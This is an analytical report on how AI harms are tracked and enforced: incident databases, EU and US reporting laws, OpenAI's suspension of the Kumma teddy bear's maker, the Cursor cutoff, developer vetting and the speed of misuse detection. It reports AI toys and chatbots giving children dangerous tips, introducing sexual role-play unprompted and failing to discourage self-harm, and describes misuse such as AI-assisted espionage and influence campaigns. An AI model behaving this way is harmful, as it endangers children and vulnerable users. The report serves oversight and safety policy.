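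This entry identifies the models because the press had that information. When a source doesn't name the developer, Atherton and McGregor forbid editors to guess based on a system's style or which products are most common. This makes the database more reliable, but an entry about the burned child might name the rabbit and not the model. Even the model name on the box may be incorrect, as the contradictions between OpenAI and several toymakers show.

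How soon an entry appears depends on the collection. The OECD's software runs daily and processes events from the previous one to four days, so the smart-glasses entry probably appeared within days of the news coverage. But the coverage described invalidated exams, so the cheating had happened earlier, and the coverage date doesn't show how long it went unnoticed.

The AI Incident Database can be much slower. For example, it dates an investment scam that impersonated Guernsey's chief minister to 1 August 2025 and lists it as incident 1288. Atherton's roundup for November 2025 to January 2026 shows that editors added incidents 1254 to 1361 in those three months, so the entry appeared three to six months after the incident. The entry still listed the AI tool as unknown.

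The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page charts the time between each incident and its first published report. The chart leaves out any further delay before editors created the database entry. The full delay, from incident to entry, matters more to someone deciding whether to recall a toy.

### What the entries leave out

Incident databases, like the press, focus on large companies in English-speaking countries. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) examined 1,901 incidents to see whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of risk involved. The main analysis excluded OpenAI because it doesn't file reports with the US securities regulator, but OpenAI had more incidents than any company that does, except Google's parent, Alphabet. This is weak evidence that OpenAI's products are unusually dangerous, since they have an enormous number of users and journalists write about them constantly.

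The study linked each incident to the companies that provided and deployed the AI system, but not to the maker of any underlying model. Adding those makers did not change the results. However, the study was about investor disclosures, so this does not show that the underlying model is unimportant for safety.

*The Agent Incident Registry* proposes a new incident database for AI agents, which can take actions such as sending messages or deleting files. It found that the OECD's monitor, AIAAIC and the MIT tracker have no explicit fields for the mechanism behind an agent's failure. The new registry requires these fields and marks them as missing when the sources don't support an answer. This is an improvement because an analyst can otherwise mistake a blank for "no".

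Coders also disagree about what a report contains. For *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two people and a language model categorised the responses to incidents, such as investigations and court action. Each person labelled 300 records without seeing the other's labels or the model's. The study measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels both coders chose by the number that either chose. If one coder chooses "investigation" and "court action" and the other chooses only "court action", the index is 0.5.

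The language model's agreement score was 0.76 with one person and 0.81 with the other, both higher than the two people's score with each other. The model's labels exactly matched the first person's in 48.3% of records and the second's in 55.0%. These labels describe what people did after an incident, so they don't show how often coders disagree about the harm. But an analyst counting court cases would get a somewhat different total depending on who did the labelling.

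Even correctly coded entries can represent very different amounts of harm. The 12 entries on chatbots and self-harm for 2025 included six individual cases and three summaries of a wider problem. One summary covered an OpenAI statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking. Mengesha and colleagues used software to estimate that the 12 entries together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, almost all of them from two of the summaries.

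### Why a rising count may not mean rising danger

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI (2026). The OECD's monthly count reached 435 at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*.

An incident count can rise because more people use a product, because each use becomes more dangerous, or because the press reports more of the harm. These invented figures show how these causes can combine.

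| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Toys in use | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Children harmed per 1,000 toys | 1 | 0.5 |
| Children harmed | 100 | 150 |
| Share of cases that become entries | 10% | 20% |
| Database entries | 10 | 30 |

The number of entries triples even though each toy has become half as dangerous. To see the improvement, an analyst must know how many toys are in use and what share of cases get reported. The databases contain neither figure, although toymakers know their own sales.

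The OECD has compared incidents with the total volume of AI news. On its public list, it noted that incidents had fallen as a share of AI news even as they got more attention. In a conference talk in January 2026, the OECD (2026) described the share as stable. Either finding suggests that much of the rise in the incident count comes from more news about AI in general. But the volume of AI news is a poor measure of how much people use AI products. A month with many stories about AI investment would lower the share even if the products were no safer.

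Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how often conversations about suicide or self-harm between Americans and chatbots included a reply that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

The researchers estimated the number of American chatbot users from ChatGPT's weekly user count and its share of web traffic. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that figure to all chatbots gave about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The researchers also used OpenAI's published test results to estimate the share of bad replies, which they put at about 60% until July 2025 and 8% by the end of that year.

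Multiplying these figures month by month gave 2.4 million conversations with bad replies in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The total rose by about two-thirds, but the rate fell from 60% to about 33%. By this estimate, a given conversation was becoming safer, although someone looking only at the total would conclude that chatbots were becoming more dangerous.

The estimate is very rough. OpenAI's tests used "challenging" conversations, so the real share of bad replies was probably lower in both years. The researchers also assumed that every chatbot behaves like ChatGPT, although Replika and Character.AI did much worse than general assistants in tests by Singapore's media regulator and FAR.AI. After allowing for some uncertainty in their figures, the researchers put the chance that use grew while the rate of bad replies fell at 59%, and the chance that both rose at 10%. The remaining 32% covered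 inconclusive results.

The exercise was possible only because OpenAI chose to publish figures from its own records. No comparable estimate exists for talking toys. Tanjaya and Pratt found that providers of closed models routinely monitor for policy violations, but found little evidence that these providers share even summaries of the results.

### Who has to report by law

Laws could fill some of these gaps by requiring companies to report what they know. Of the four most important reporting duties, only one applies to application developers.

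| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Reaches application developers? | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Companies that put high-risk AI systems on the market | A serious incident | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for a widespread breach or major infrastructure failure | Yes, if the product is high-risk | Originally due in August 2026, but the EU moved to postpone the high-risk rules |
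| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | No | Since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, meaning those trained with the most computing power | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | No | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | A safety incident | 72 hours | No | From January 2027 |

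Under the EU's AI Act, the "provider" of an AI system is whoever puts it on the market under their own name. For a talking toy rabbit, that is normally the toymaker, not the company that made the model.

Article 73 would require the toymaker to report a serious incident to a national authority only if the rabbit counted as high-risk. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to someone's health, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Under the Act as passed, a toy is high-risk only if its AI is a safety component or the product itself, and toy-safety law requires an outside body to assess the toy. Talking to children doesn't make a toy high-risk by itself. A tutor that grades pupils could be high-risk because the Act lists some educational uses as high-risk, but an ordinary coding assistant probably isn't.

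The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for most systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as toys. On that timetable, no application developer would have to report under Article 73 in December 2026.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers only the makers of the most capable general-purpose models. The Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2026. The EU's code of practice, which model makers can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reporting serious incidents, depending on the harm.

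A model provider may struggle to explain what went wrong in another company's product. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), a draft of the code called for the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable" and a description of the outputs that led to the incident. The provider might already have deleted the conversation by the time it heard about the burned child. The toymaker might still have it, but Article 55 doesn't require the toymaker to report anything.

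The American laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, set a higher threshold for reporting. According to Mengesha and colleagues, they cover catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model. A burned hand would not qualify, and in most cases neither would the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a companion app.

Another California law, SB 243, does apply to companies that operate companion chatbots. As passed in October 2025, it requires them to report to the state each year, starting in July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. California will then have a count of users who appeared to be in danger, but not of cases in which the chatbot made things worse.

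As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required reports specifically about AI incidents. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define the kinds of incident and start with voluntary reporting, according to *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026).

Reports under these laws may never reach the public databases. In the EU they go to different authorities, and nobody has to combine or publish them. A parent who wanted to know whether the same toy had hurt other children would still have to search the news.

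### What aviation does differently

McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, modeled it on aviation, where airlines and regulators study accidents and near misses so that the same failure doesn't happen twice. According to the AI Incident Database, decades of such improvements have cut deaths per passenger mile 81-fold since 1970. AI incident counts are not adjusted in this way for how much the systems are used.

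Reporting alone doesn't make anything safer. Stein and Dunlop note that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it leads to standard corrective actions, and that transport accident investigations have sharply reduced deaths only in high-income countries.

Aviation also encourages people to report mistakes by treating the first failure as a chance to learn rather than punishing it. AI companies have nearly the opposite incentive because, as McGregor points out, a company's written account of harm its product caused could be used against it in court. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, and roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. A toymaker's lawyer could reasonably advise staff not to record an incident such as the toy rabbit teaching a child to light a match.

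McGregor suggests that companies collect incidents privately and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. This could fix the toy rabbit, but it wouldn't help another toymaker avoid the same fault. He advises governments to begin with security incidents, because companies already accept reporting them. Such a system would cover an attacker who tricked a toy into revealing a child's address, but not a toy that gave dangerous advice without an attacker.

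## Enforcing the terms of API access

Model providers can force changes in products they didn't build by cutting off the developer's access or threatening to, because a product such as a talking toy can't hold a conversation without a model. OpenAI, for example, suspended the maker of a talking teddy bear about a day after PIRG published the bear's remarks on sexual fetishes. Ten days later the bear was on sale again, possibly running on another company's model. A suspension works only if the provider can find the right account, and it achieves little if the developer can easily switch models.

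### Who answers for what a child hears

An application developer accepts the provider's terms, including the usage policy, when it opens an account. A child who plays with a toy built on the provider's model has no agreement with the provider, so the provider holds the developer responsible for everyone who uses the product. OpenAI took this position in 2025 when Murray and colleagues asked about such toys, pointing them to its usage policies, which require developers to "keep minors safe" and forbid exposing minors to graphic sexual or violent content.

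A developer that serves adults can pass on some of this responsibility by making its users accept usage rules, but this doesn't work when the users are five-year-olds. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) quotes Rachel Franz of the child-advocacy group Fairplay calling it "ridiculous to expect young children to avoid potential harm here".

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have different rules on products for children. OpenAI says ChatGPT isn't meant for children under 13, but it lets other companies put its models in toys for much younger children. It also told Murray and colleagues that nobody under 13 may use any of its models. These positions are consistent only if the toymaker, not the child, counts as the user. In a letter to the Federal Trade Commission in March 2026, Senator Gillibrand's office questioned why OpenAI had agreed to work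 with the toy company Mattel.

Anthropic limits its own chatbot to adults. In 2024 it announced that developers could build products for minors on its API if they added certain safety features and told users that the product used AI.

Google forbids developers from using the Gemini API in products for under-18s. Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* names BubblePal stuffed animals and Miko robots as products that use it anyway. Murray and colleagues found a case study on Google Cloud's website that seems to imply that Gemini helps provide the guardrails on Miko's products. Google may apply different terms to its cloud customers, but if it doesn't, it was advertising a use of Gemini that its own terms forbid.

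Making the developer responsible seems less fair when the fault is in the model. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, and that weakness carries over to every toy that uses its models. But a toymaker can limit the damage. In PIRG's tests, the Miko 3 robot remembered almost nothing from one question to the next, which made it dull to talk to but also made conversations unlikely to escalate.

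### What providers ask at sign-up

Companies can start enforcing their rules when a developer applies for access. *AI chatbots aren't for kids* (2026), a PIRG report published in March, argues that AI companies barely vet the developers who pay for their models.

According to Gadget Review, PIRG's researchers applied to five providers as "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", a name that showed both the product and the consumer group behind it. Only Anthropic asked what they planned to build.

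The test is good evidence of how little most providers know about a developer who has just signed up. It is weaker evidence about what happens later, because the simulated teddy bear that PIRG built on three of the platforms never went on sale, and a provider might have asked questions if thousands of children had been using it. Anthropic's questions work only if the applicant tells the truth.

The answers would still be useful. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the report, told Landymore that an AI company should at least want a list of everyone who says they are making a product for children. With that list, a provider could find the right account soon after a complaint. It could also more easily remove a developer that had lied at sign-up, since it is much easier to prove that an answer was false than that a toy is unsafe.

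OpenAI could compile part of the list without asking anyone. PIRG found more than 20 toys whose sellers claimed to use OpenAI's models. OpenAI could search the same shops and check whether it had an account for each maker. Some of the claims would turn out to be false, but OpenAI would presumably still want to know who is using its name.

### The complaint about Kumma

Kumma is a $99 teddy bear made by FoloToy, a Singapore-based company. PIRG bought it for a November 2025 report, along with the Curio rocket, the Miko 3 and a plastic robot that couldn't stay online long enough for useful testing.

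The researchers asked the three working toys about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs, violence and religion. They also looked at privacy, parental controls and features that encouraged long use, such as objecting when the user wanted to leave. Some exchanges were short, and others lasted from ten minutes to an hour. The researchers set the age to 5 on the rocket and the Miko 3, but Kumma had no age setting. They noted that the toys gave different answers to the same question, and described their results as a sample. They didn't count good and bad answers, so the test doesn't show how often Kumma gave either kind.

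Kumma used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, and owners could pick other models through a web page. The worst answers came from two companies' models.

| Model | What Kumma said |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Detailed descriptions of sexual practices, in longer conversations |
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | How to light a match, step by step |

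In one conversation, a researcher talked about the cartoon character Peppa Pig and activities for a date, then used the word "kink". Kumma listed several sexual practices and asked which would be the most fun to explore. In longer conversations it brought up role-play between teachers and students, and between parents and children, without the researcher suggesting either.

PIRG accepts that a child is unlikely to ask such questions in the same way. Its most damaging evidence is that Kumma introduced new sexual topics itself, which doesn't depend on a child's persistence. Testers who asked only a few short questions would have missed most of this, because all three toys tended to dodge mature topics early in a conversation.

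OpenAI could act on only some of these findings, because the match-lighting answer came from Mistral's model. Landymore later attributed the tips on knives and pills to Mistral in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, although PIRG had recorded them while Kumma was running GPT-4o. Anyone who complains about a product that offers several models should note which one gave each answer, or the complaint may go to the wrong company.

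OpenAI told PIRG that it monitors its services for policy breaches, but it announced the suspension only after PIRG published its findings. Its monitoring may have missed the conversations, or flagged them without anyone realising that they came from a teddy bear.

### Matching the product to an account

Once a provider has a credible complaint, it has to work out which of its customers made the product. This was apparently easy with Kumma. OpenAI told PIRG it had suspended "this developer", so it evidently knew of a FoloToy account.

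In December 2025, PIRG published tests of the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, an $84.99 toy for children aged three and up. Its seller claimed that it used GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the model in Kumma. Futurism reported that the bunny defined "kink" when asked and introduced new sexual concepts unprompted. OpenAI said it had seen no API activity from Alilo's domain, which made this case much harder than PIRG's previous one.

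Searching for a company's domain, the part of an email or web address that identifies it, is a sensible first check, but it finds only developers who sign up or connect using that domain. It would miss an engineer who used a personal email address, a contractor who ran the toy's server, or a gateway that forwarded Alilo's requests among thousands of others. OpenAI's answer therefore doesn't show whether the bunny used its model.

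A provider and a tester could settle most such cases together:

1. The tester says a nonsense phrase to the toy, such as five unrelated words, and notes the exact time.
2. The tester repeats it a few times, in case the toy's speech recognition gets a word wrong.
3. The provider searches its logs for the phrase before it deletes them, which for OpenAI usually means within 30 days.

If the tester picks five words at random from a list of 2,000, there are about 32 quadrillion possible phrases (2,000⁵), so a match at the right time would almost certainly come from the toy. If the account belonged to a gateway, the gateway could search its own records for the customer. A failed search would be less conclusive, because the toymaker might have zero data retention or be running an open-weight model. PIRG's conversations about Peppa Pig and kink were probably distinctive enough to search for without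 a nonsense phrase.

Toymakers could make monitoring easier by naming the model they use and the company that hosts it. In January 2026, more than 100 organisations, child-health experts and others wrote to AI toy manufacturers asking them to be more transparent and to publish their answers to a Senate inquiry, according to Fairplay's *100+ Experts and Organizations Urge Transparency from AI Toy Companies* (2026). A printed model name can be false, but a provider can check it against its customer records.

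### Suspension and the bear's return

PIRG released its report on 13 November 2025. FoloToy first promised to withdraw only Kumma. Futurism reported that on the Friday, apparently the next day, OpenAI confirmed it had cut off FoloToy's access, and FoloToy said it was suspending sales of all its products for a company-wide safety audit. OpenAI said FoloToy had broken its ban on exploiting, endangering or sexualising anyone under 18. The cutoff came much faster than it would have under OpenAI's automatic process for GPT-5, which usually gives a developer seven days after a warning, although OpenAI may have warned FoloToy privately.

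Sales resumed on Monday 24 November. FoloToy said it had spent a full week on review and testing and had strengthened its content filters. Reporters then found conflicting evidence about which model the bear was using. Landymore found two versions of GPT-5.1 among the options on FoloToy's web portal. Gizmodo's *AI Teddy Bear That Talked Fetishes and Knives Is Back* reported that FoloToy's website described its toys as "powered by GPT-4o". A few days later, The Star's *AI teddy back on the market* (2025) reported that the website named a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

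| Date | Source of the claim | What the bear supposedly used |
|---|---|---|
| Late November 2025 | FoloToy's portal | GPT-5.1 as an option |
| Late November 2025 | FoloToy's website | GPT-4o |
| 27 November 2025 | FoloToy's website | A chatbot from ByteDance's Coze |
| March 2026 | FoloToy | GPT-5.1 as an option |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | Nothing from FoloToy's account, which was still suspended |

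The headline on Landymore's article, that OpenAI had restored access, was probably wrong, since neither company had confirmed it and OpenAI later told PIRG that access was still revoked. The move to Coze fits OpenAI's account best, but it doesn't explain why FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1 in March. FoloToy may have left old text on its website or offered several models at once.

The suspension probably helped take FoloToy's toys off sale for ten days shortly before Christmas, though FoloToy cited PIRG's report as its reason, so the bad publicity alone might have been enough. The suspension also gave FoloToy a reason to stop using GPT-4o, the model behind the sexual conversations.

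In principle, suspending API access affects toys that have already been sold, which a halt in sales does not. If Kumma had depended entirely on OpenAI, every bear would have stopped talking at once, whether or not parents had heard about a recall. But FoloToy had already connected other models, including the one that had produced instructions for lighting a match, so it could keep the bears talking.

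The suspension may have made Kumma harder to monitor. If the bear now runs on Coze, its conversations no longer pass through OpenAI's classifiers, and OpenAI can no longer pressure FoloToy by threatening to cut off its access. Whether children are safer depends on how the replacement model answers. To find out, a tester would have to buy another bear and repeat PIRG's tests, including the hour-long conversations, on each model the bear offers.

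### Appeals and figures

A suspended developer needs a way to correct a mistake or show that it has fixed its product. Parents also need to know how the case ended. When Landymore asked OpenAI and FoloToy whether access had been restored, neither replied. For the next three months, outsiders had no good way to tell whether FoloToy had won an appeal or got around the ban.

OpenAI named the rule that FoloToy had broken but didn't say which answers broke it. Another toymaker would therefore struggle to tell whether tips on where to find knives are enough for a suspension, or whether only the sexual role-play is. A short published decision could clarify this without revealing any child's conversation.

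Providers could also publish enforcement figures that separate API developers from individual accounts. OpenAI told PIRG that it takes action against developers who break its rules but gave no numbers. A combined total would hide how many people the closures affect. Suppose a provider closes 100,000 accounts in a year, of which 50 belong to developers with 10,000 end users each and the rest belong to individuals. The developers would account for 0.05% of the closures, but their end users would be about 83% of the people affected.

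The most useful figure would be the share of complaints about named products that the provider matched to an account. Alilo would look like an exception if OpenAI could find the accounts behind 18 of 20 toys, but if it could find only five, bans would depend mostly on luck.

### Cutting off Cursor

OpenAI decided to stop supplying Cursor, a popular coding tool, for reasons unrelated to how the tool behaved. On 28 August 2026, it notified SpaceX, Cursor's new owner, that it intended to end the contract and proposed 12 November as the cutoff date.

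In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said that, given its experience with Elon Musk's companies, it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms of service. Twitter and xAI are now part of SpaceX. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of wrongdoing, and it praised Cursor's team.

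Distrust of an owner can be a reasonable ground for ending access. Providers rely heavily on developers to be honest about what they build and who uses it, and OpenAI said it needed more assurance as its models became more capable. The contract also gave OpenAI only a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed hands, and that time would have run out before any misuse came to light. OpenAI could presumably still have ended the contract over a proven breach.

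But OpenAI also sells a competing tool, Codex. IDC, a market research firm, argues in *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the decision turns access to models into "a competitive instrument" and strengthens Codex. Hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it planned to provide more computing power for its Claude models in Cursor, according to a news report carried by Euronext. Anthropic competes with both companies but has a partnership with SpaceX. The two providers made opposite decisions about the same product and owner, and both decisions suited their commercial interests, so neither is much use as evidence of how risky Cursor was.

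Cursor was also far better able than FoloToy to cope with losing access. Its custom contract entitled it to 76 days' notice, one of its co-founders was in talks with OpenAI, and it could use models from several other companies. By its own account, OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of its users' traffic. A small developer on standard terms whose product was built around one model might have to close if it lost access.

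The cutoff wasn't complete either. According to IDC, programmers could keep using supported OpenAI models in Cursor with their own API keys, the passwords that link requests to a paying account. Cursor's traffic would then reach OpenAI under many separate accounts instead of one. OpenAI would know more about each user but find it harder to recognise the product or notice a pattern across its users.

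### How strictly to vet developers

Cross finds it inconsistent that companies with no child-safe chatbot of their own let anyone with a credit card build one from the same technology. The Kumma case supports her, because a few minutes of review would have raised questions. FoloToy gave no age range for the bear, and its website, unlike some competitors', didn't claim strong guardrails.

Reviewing every developer would take a lot of staff time. Suppose a million developers sign up each year, and one in 1,000 is making a product for children. Spending ten minutes on each applicant would take about 167,000 hours, or the work of more than 90 full-time staff. If the provider instead asked applicants only whether their product was for children, and spent two hours reviewing each one that was, the reviews would take 2,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person. Applicants who lied would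 get through, but the provider could catch some of them later by searching shops for products that mention its name.

Checking the applicant's identity would also help, since asking about the product wouldn't stop a suspended developer from returning under another name. Checking company registration and payment details would make that harder, though a determined developer could still buy access through a gateway.

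Such checks would burden small developers most. A large toy company has lawyers to fill in forms, while a student making a bedtime-story app may have no company to register. Some small developers would give up, and others would turn to open-weight models. A provider could avoid much of this by letting anyone experiment at once under a low limit on requests, and asking for more information only when a children's product is about to go on sale. PIRG could still have built its simulated bear in 15 minutes, but the limit would have prevented the bear from serving thousands of children.

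Stricter vetting also gives providers more power over companies they compete with. A provider that planned to sell its own tutor could reject a rival's tutor on safety grounds, and the rival would have trouble proving the real motive. It would help if providers gave written reasons, allowed appeals to someone outside their sales and product teams, and gave notice whenever the provider objects to a product's owner and nobody is in immediate danger. OpenAI gave Cursor notice but suspended FoloToy almost at once, and both decisions seem right.

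Vetting can't cover what a developer changes later. FoloToy could have passed a review with GPT-4o and added Mistral's model the next day. A provider could learn more by buying and testing finished products. The 20 or so toys whose makers claim to use OpenAI's models cost about $100 each, so OpenAI could buy one of each for around $2,000 and search its own logs for every conversation its testers had.

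## How early each method finds misuse, and at what cost

OpenAI suspended FoloToy about a day after PIRG published its findings, but it isn't clear how long the bear had been giving such answers by then. In other published cases, too, providers usually reveal roughly when they banned an account, but often not when the misuse began or when they first noticed it. Automatic blocks are probably the fastest method and incident databases among the slowest, though nobody seems to have timed the methods on the same set of cases.

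### Why published cases make detection look fast

Nobody has a complete list of misuse, so the published cases are only the ones somebody caught. If ten developers start breaking a provider's rules on the same day, and the provider catches six after 30 days and never catches the other four, its published cases will show an average delay of 30 days. That average leaves out the four developers it never caught.

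Providers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse". Anthropic has also analysed a larger set of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but this set includes only accounts that its automated safeguards and investigators found.

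### Three parts of the delay

Suppose a toymaker updates its talking rabbit on 1 March, and the new version will explain how to light a match.

| Part of the delay | What happens | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Until a signal exists | A child first asks about matches on 4 March | 3 |
| Until someone looks | The toymaker's staff read the flagged conversation on 20 March | 16 |
| Until someone acts | The toymaker fixes the rabbit on 27 March | 7 |

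The detection delay ends when the staff read the conversation, so it is 19 days, but the rabbit is dangerous for 26.

The methods differ most in how soon they can detect misuse. A tester can ask about matches on the day of the update. A classifier can flag the problem only once a child asks about matches, and an incident database usually records it only after a child has been burned.

The second part often depends on how frequently someone checks. If checks happen every *T* days and misuse is equally likely to begin at any time, the wait ranges from zero to *T* days and averages *T*/2. Monthly checks thus add about 15 days before review begins, and daily checks add half a day.

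This assumes that every check finds the misuse. If each check finds it with probability *p*, it takes 1/*p* checks on average. The first check comes after *T*/2 days on average and each later one adds *T* days, so the average wait is *T* × (1/*p* − 1/2) days. If a toy answers 5% of questions badly, a tester who asks five questions once a month would take about 118 days on average to find a fault, and one who asks 20 would take about 32. Splitting the 20 questions into four sessions a month would only shorten the wait to 29 days.

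Misuse can also end before the next check. Anthropic describes a criminal who attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days. A monthly check that covered only the current day's activity would have had about a 13% chance of falling within those four days. A monthly search of stored logs could have found the attack afterwards, if the provider still had the logs from those days.

### Dated cases from 2025 and 2026

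The first case below comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), and the next six come from Anthropic's 2026 report. The last two are the campaigns in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026.

| Case | Activity began | Provider noticed | Provider acted | What raised the alarm | Product or direct account |
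|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored espionage | Unknown | Mid-September 2025 | Over the next ten days | Sustained attack activity | Direct |
| French agency's fake news sites | Mid-2025 | 11 September 2025 or later | December 2025 or later | Investigations into influence operations | Direct, feeding the agency's own sites |
| Election-manipulation platform for Malaysia | By 10 May 2026 | Unknown | By the end of August 2026 | Internal detection | Product for paying clients |
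| Surveillance platform for Iran and the Gulf | Unknown | Unknown | June 2026 | Unknown | Product at pilot stage |
| Russian drone-swarm software | Mid-May 2026 | Unknown | By the end of August 2026 | Investigation into weapons work | Direct |
| Fake grassroots posts in Kenya | Unknown | Unknown | By the end of August 2026 | Tip from OpenAI | Direct |
| Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic | Unknown | Unknown | By the end of August 2026 | Tip from the project All Eyes on Wagner | Direct |
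| Iranian fake journalists | By July 2025 | Unknown | By 8 October 2026 | Unknown | Direct |
| Russian front "research centre" | By May 2026 | Unknown | By 8 October 2026 | Unknown | Direct |

These dates are not enough to calculate an average detection delay, because only the French case has both a start date and a detection date, and that detection date is uncertain. The agency's sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other on 11 September 2025, but Anthropic may have noticed this later. If it noticed that day, it took at least 11 more weeks to ban the account, since its report covers only disruptions from December onwards. A provider may have good reason to wait, because banning one account can warn the owners of the other accounts.

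The Iranian campaign apparently lasted much longer. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) dates the campaign's earliest known article to July 2025 and its latest to October 2026. If ChatGPT helped with the first article, the misuse may have gone on for more than a year. Antoniuk doesn't say when OpenAI noticed, so slow detection, a long investigation or both could explain the delay. The Russian campaign's start date is even less certain, because it rests on the operators' own claim that they used a forged email address in May 2026, reported in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

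A provider may also see only part of a campaign. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI increasingly disrupted people who seemed to be using several companies' models. The earliest activity in one provider's records may therefore come months after the campaign began.

Anthropic's 2026 report describes nine influence operations. Anthropic says it found two through outside tips and the other seven through its own detections or investigations. Even a provider's own investigation can start from public material. One of OpenAI's began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a much larger Russian operation.

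### What the cases show about products

None of these cases resembles a faulty toy or tutor. The Malaysian and Gulf platforms were products, but their makers designed them for misuse and used Claude to help build them. Anthropic could therefore find the misuse in the makers' own requests, without inferring what the product was from customers' conversations.

Finding and banning a product's developer doesn't always stop the product. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform that covers about 25 million SIM cards. The platform ran on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant from Claude.

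Attackers can also use stolen API keys to hide misuse in an honest developer's traffic. Anthropic found one attacker who used a customer's stolen key for roughly three weeks, and another who ran a campaign on stolen keys for a month. Such traffic appears in a provider's records under the name of the company that owns the key.

### How early is early enough

Some misuse causes harm within hours. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In the espionage case, each of Claude's tasks looked legitimate on its own, so the attack raised no alarm until it had gone on for some time and the attackers had already broken into a handful of organisations. A ten-day investigation can limit this kind of attack, but preventing the theft requires blocking the attack while it is happening.

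Influence campaigns are usually slower, and measuring how many people they reached before the ban may be more useful. Anthropic uses the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One (content confined to one community on one platform) to Category Six. The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles but reached only Category Two because few real people responded. The Central African campaign reached Category Four through daily radio broadcasts. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI rated the Russian campaign in Latin America Category Five, the highest rating of any campaign it had disrupted.

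By this standard, Anthropic caught the Gulf surveillance platform early even though the start date is unknown. It banned the account during the pilot and found no evidence that anyone had used the later stages against real targets.

### Planting known violations

A seeded test avoids the problem of not knowing when misuse began. With the provider's permission, a small team plants violations on known dates and records which ones the provider's staff find, and when. The reviewers shouldn't know which cases are planted, but someone senior has to, so that nobody reports a tester to the police.

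The team could test how well a provider monitors other companies' products by opening 50 developer accounts under different names. Each account would run a simulated talking toy on a model whose terms forbid products for children. If the provider found 30 of them within three months, its recall would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 72%.

The measurement of delay would also include the 20 missed accounts. If the provider found the 25th toy on day 40, it found half of the toys within 40 days and the rest later or not at all. Published cases can't provide this figure.

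The provider could also use the result to estimate real misuse. If it found 90 real forbidden toys in the same three months, a recall of 60% would imply about 150 in total. This estimate holds only if real toys are as easy to find as pretend ones. Real toys have more traffic and a shop listing, which makes them easier to find, but their makers may try harder to hide them.

No provider appears to have published a test like this of its whole monitoring system. In the closest one, Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on invented conversations, but that test doesn't show whether or how soon a busy analyst would have noticed a harmful cluster.

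Testers can't plant every kind of violation. They can't lawfully create child sexual abuse material, for example, and would have to aim any test cyberattack at the team's own servers. Planting a false injury in an incident database would mislead the public, so it would be better to take real injuries from court records and count how many the database already contains.

### Estimating the total from overlapping lists

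Two lists of real cases can also give an estimate of how many cases are on neither. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals.

Suppose testers find 40 products that break a rule, customers' reports identify 30, and six products are on both lists. The testers found six of the 30 reported products, or 20%. If they also found 20% of all the offending products, their 40 are a fifth of the total:

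40 × 30 ÷ 6 = 200

The two lists contain 64 different products (40 + 30 − 6), so about 136 would be on neither.

The estimate is rough because the overlap is small. Four shared products would give an estimate of 300, and ten would give 120. A common correction for small samples lowers the estimate from 200 to 181, with a 95% confidence interval of about 115 to 330.

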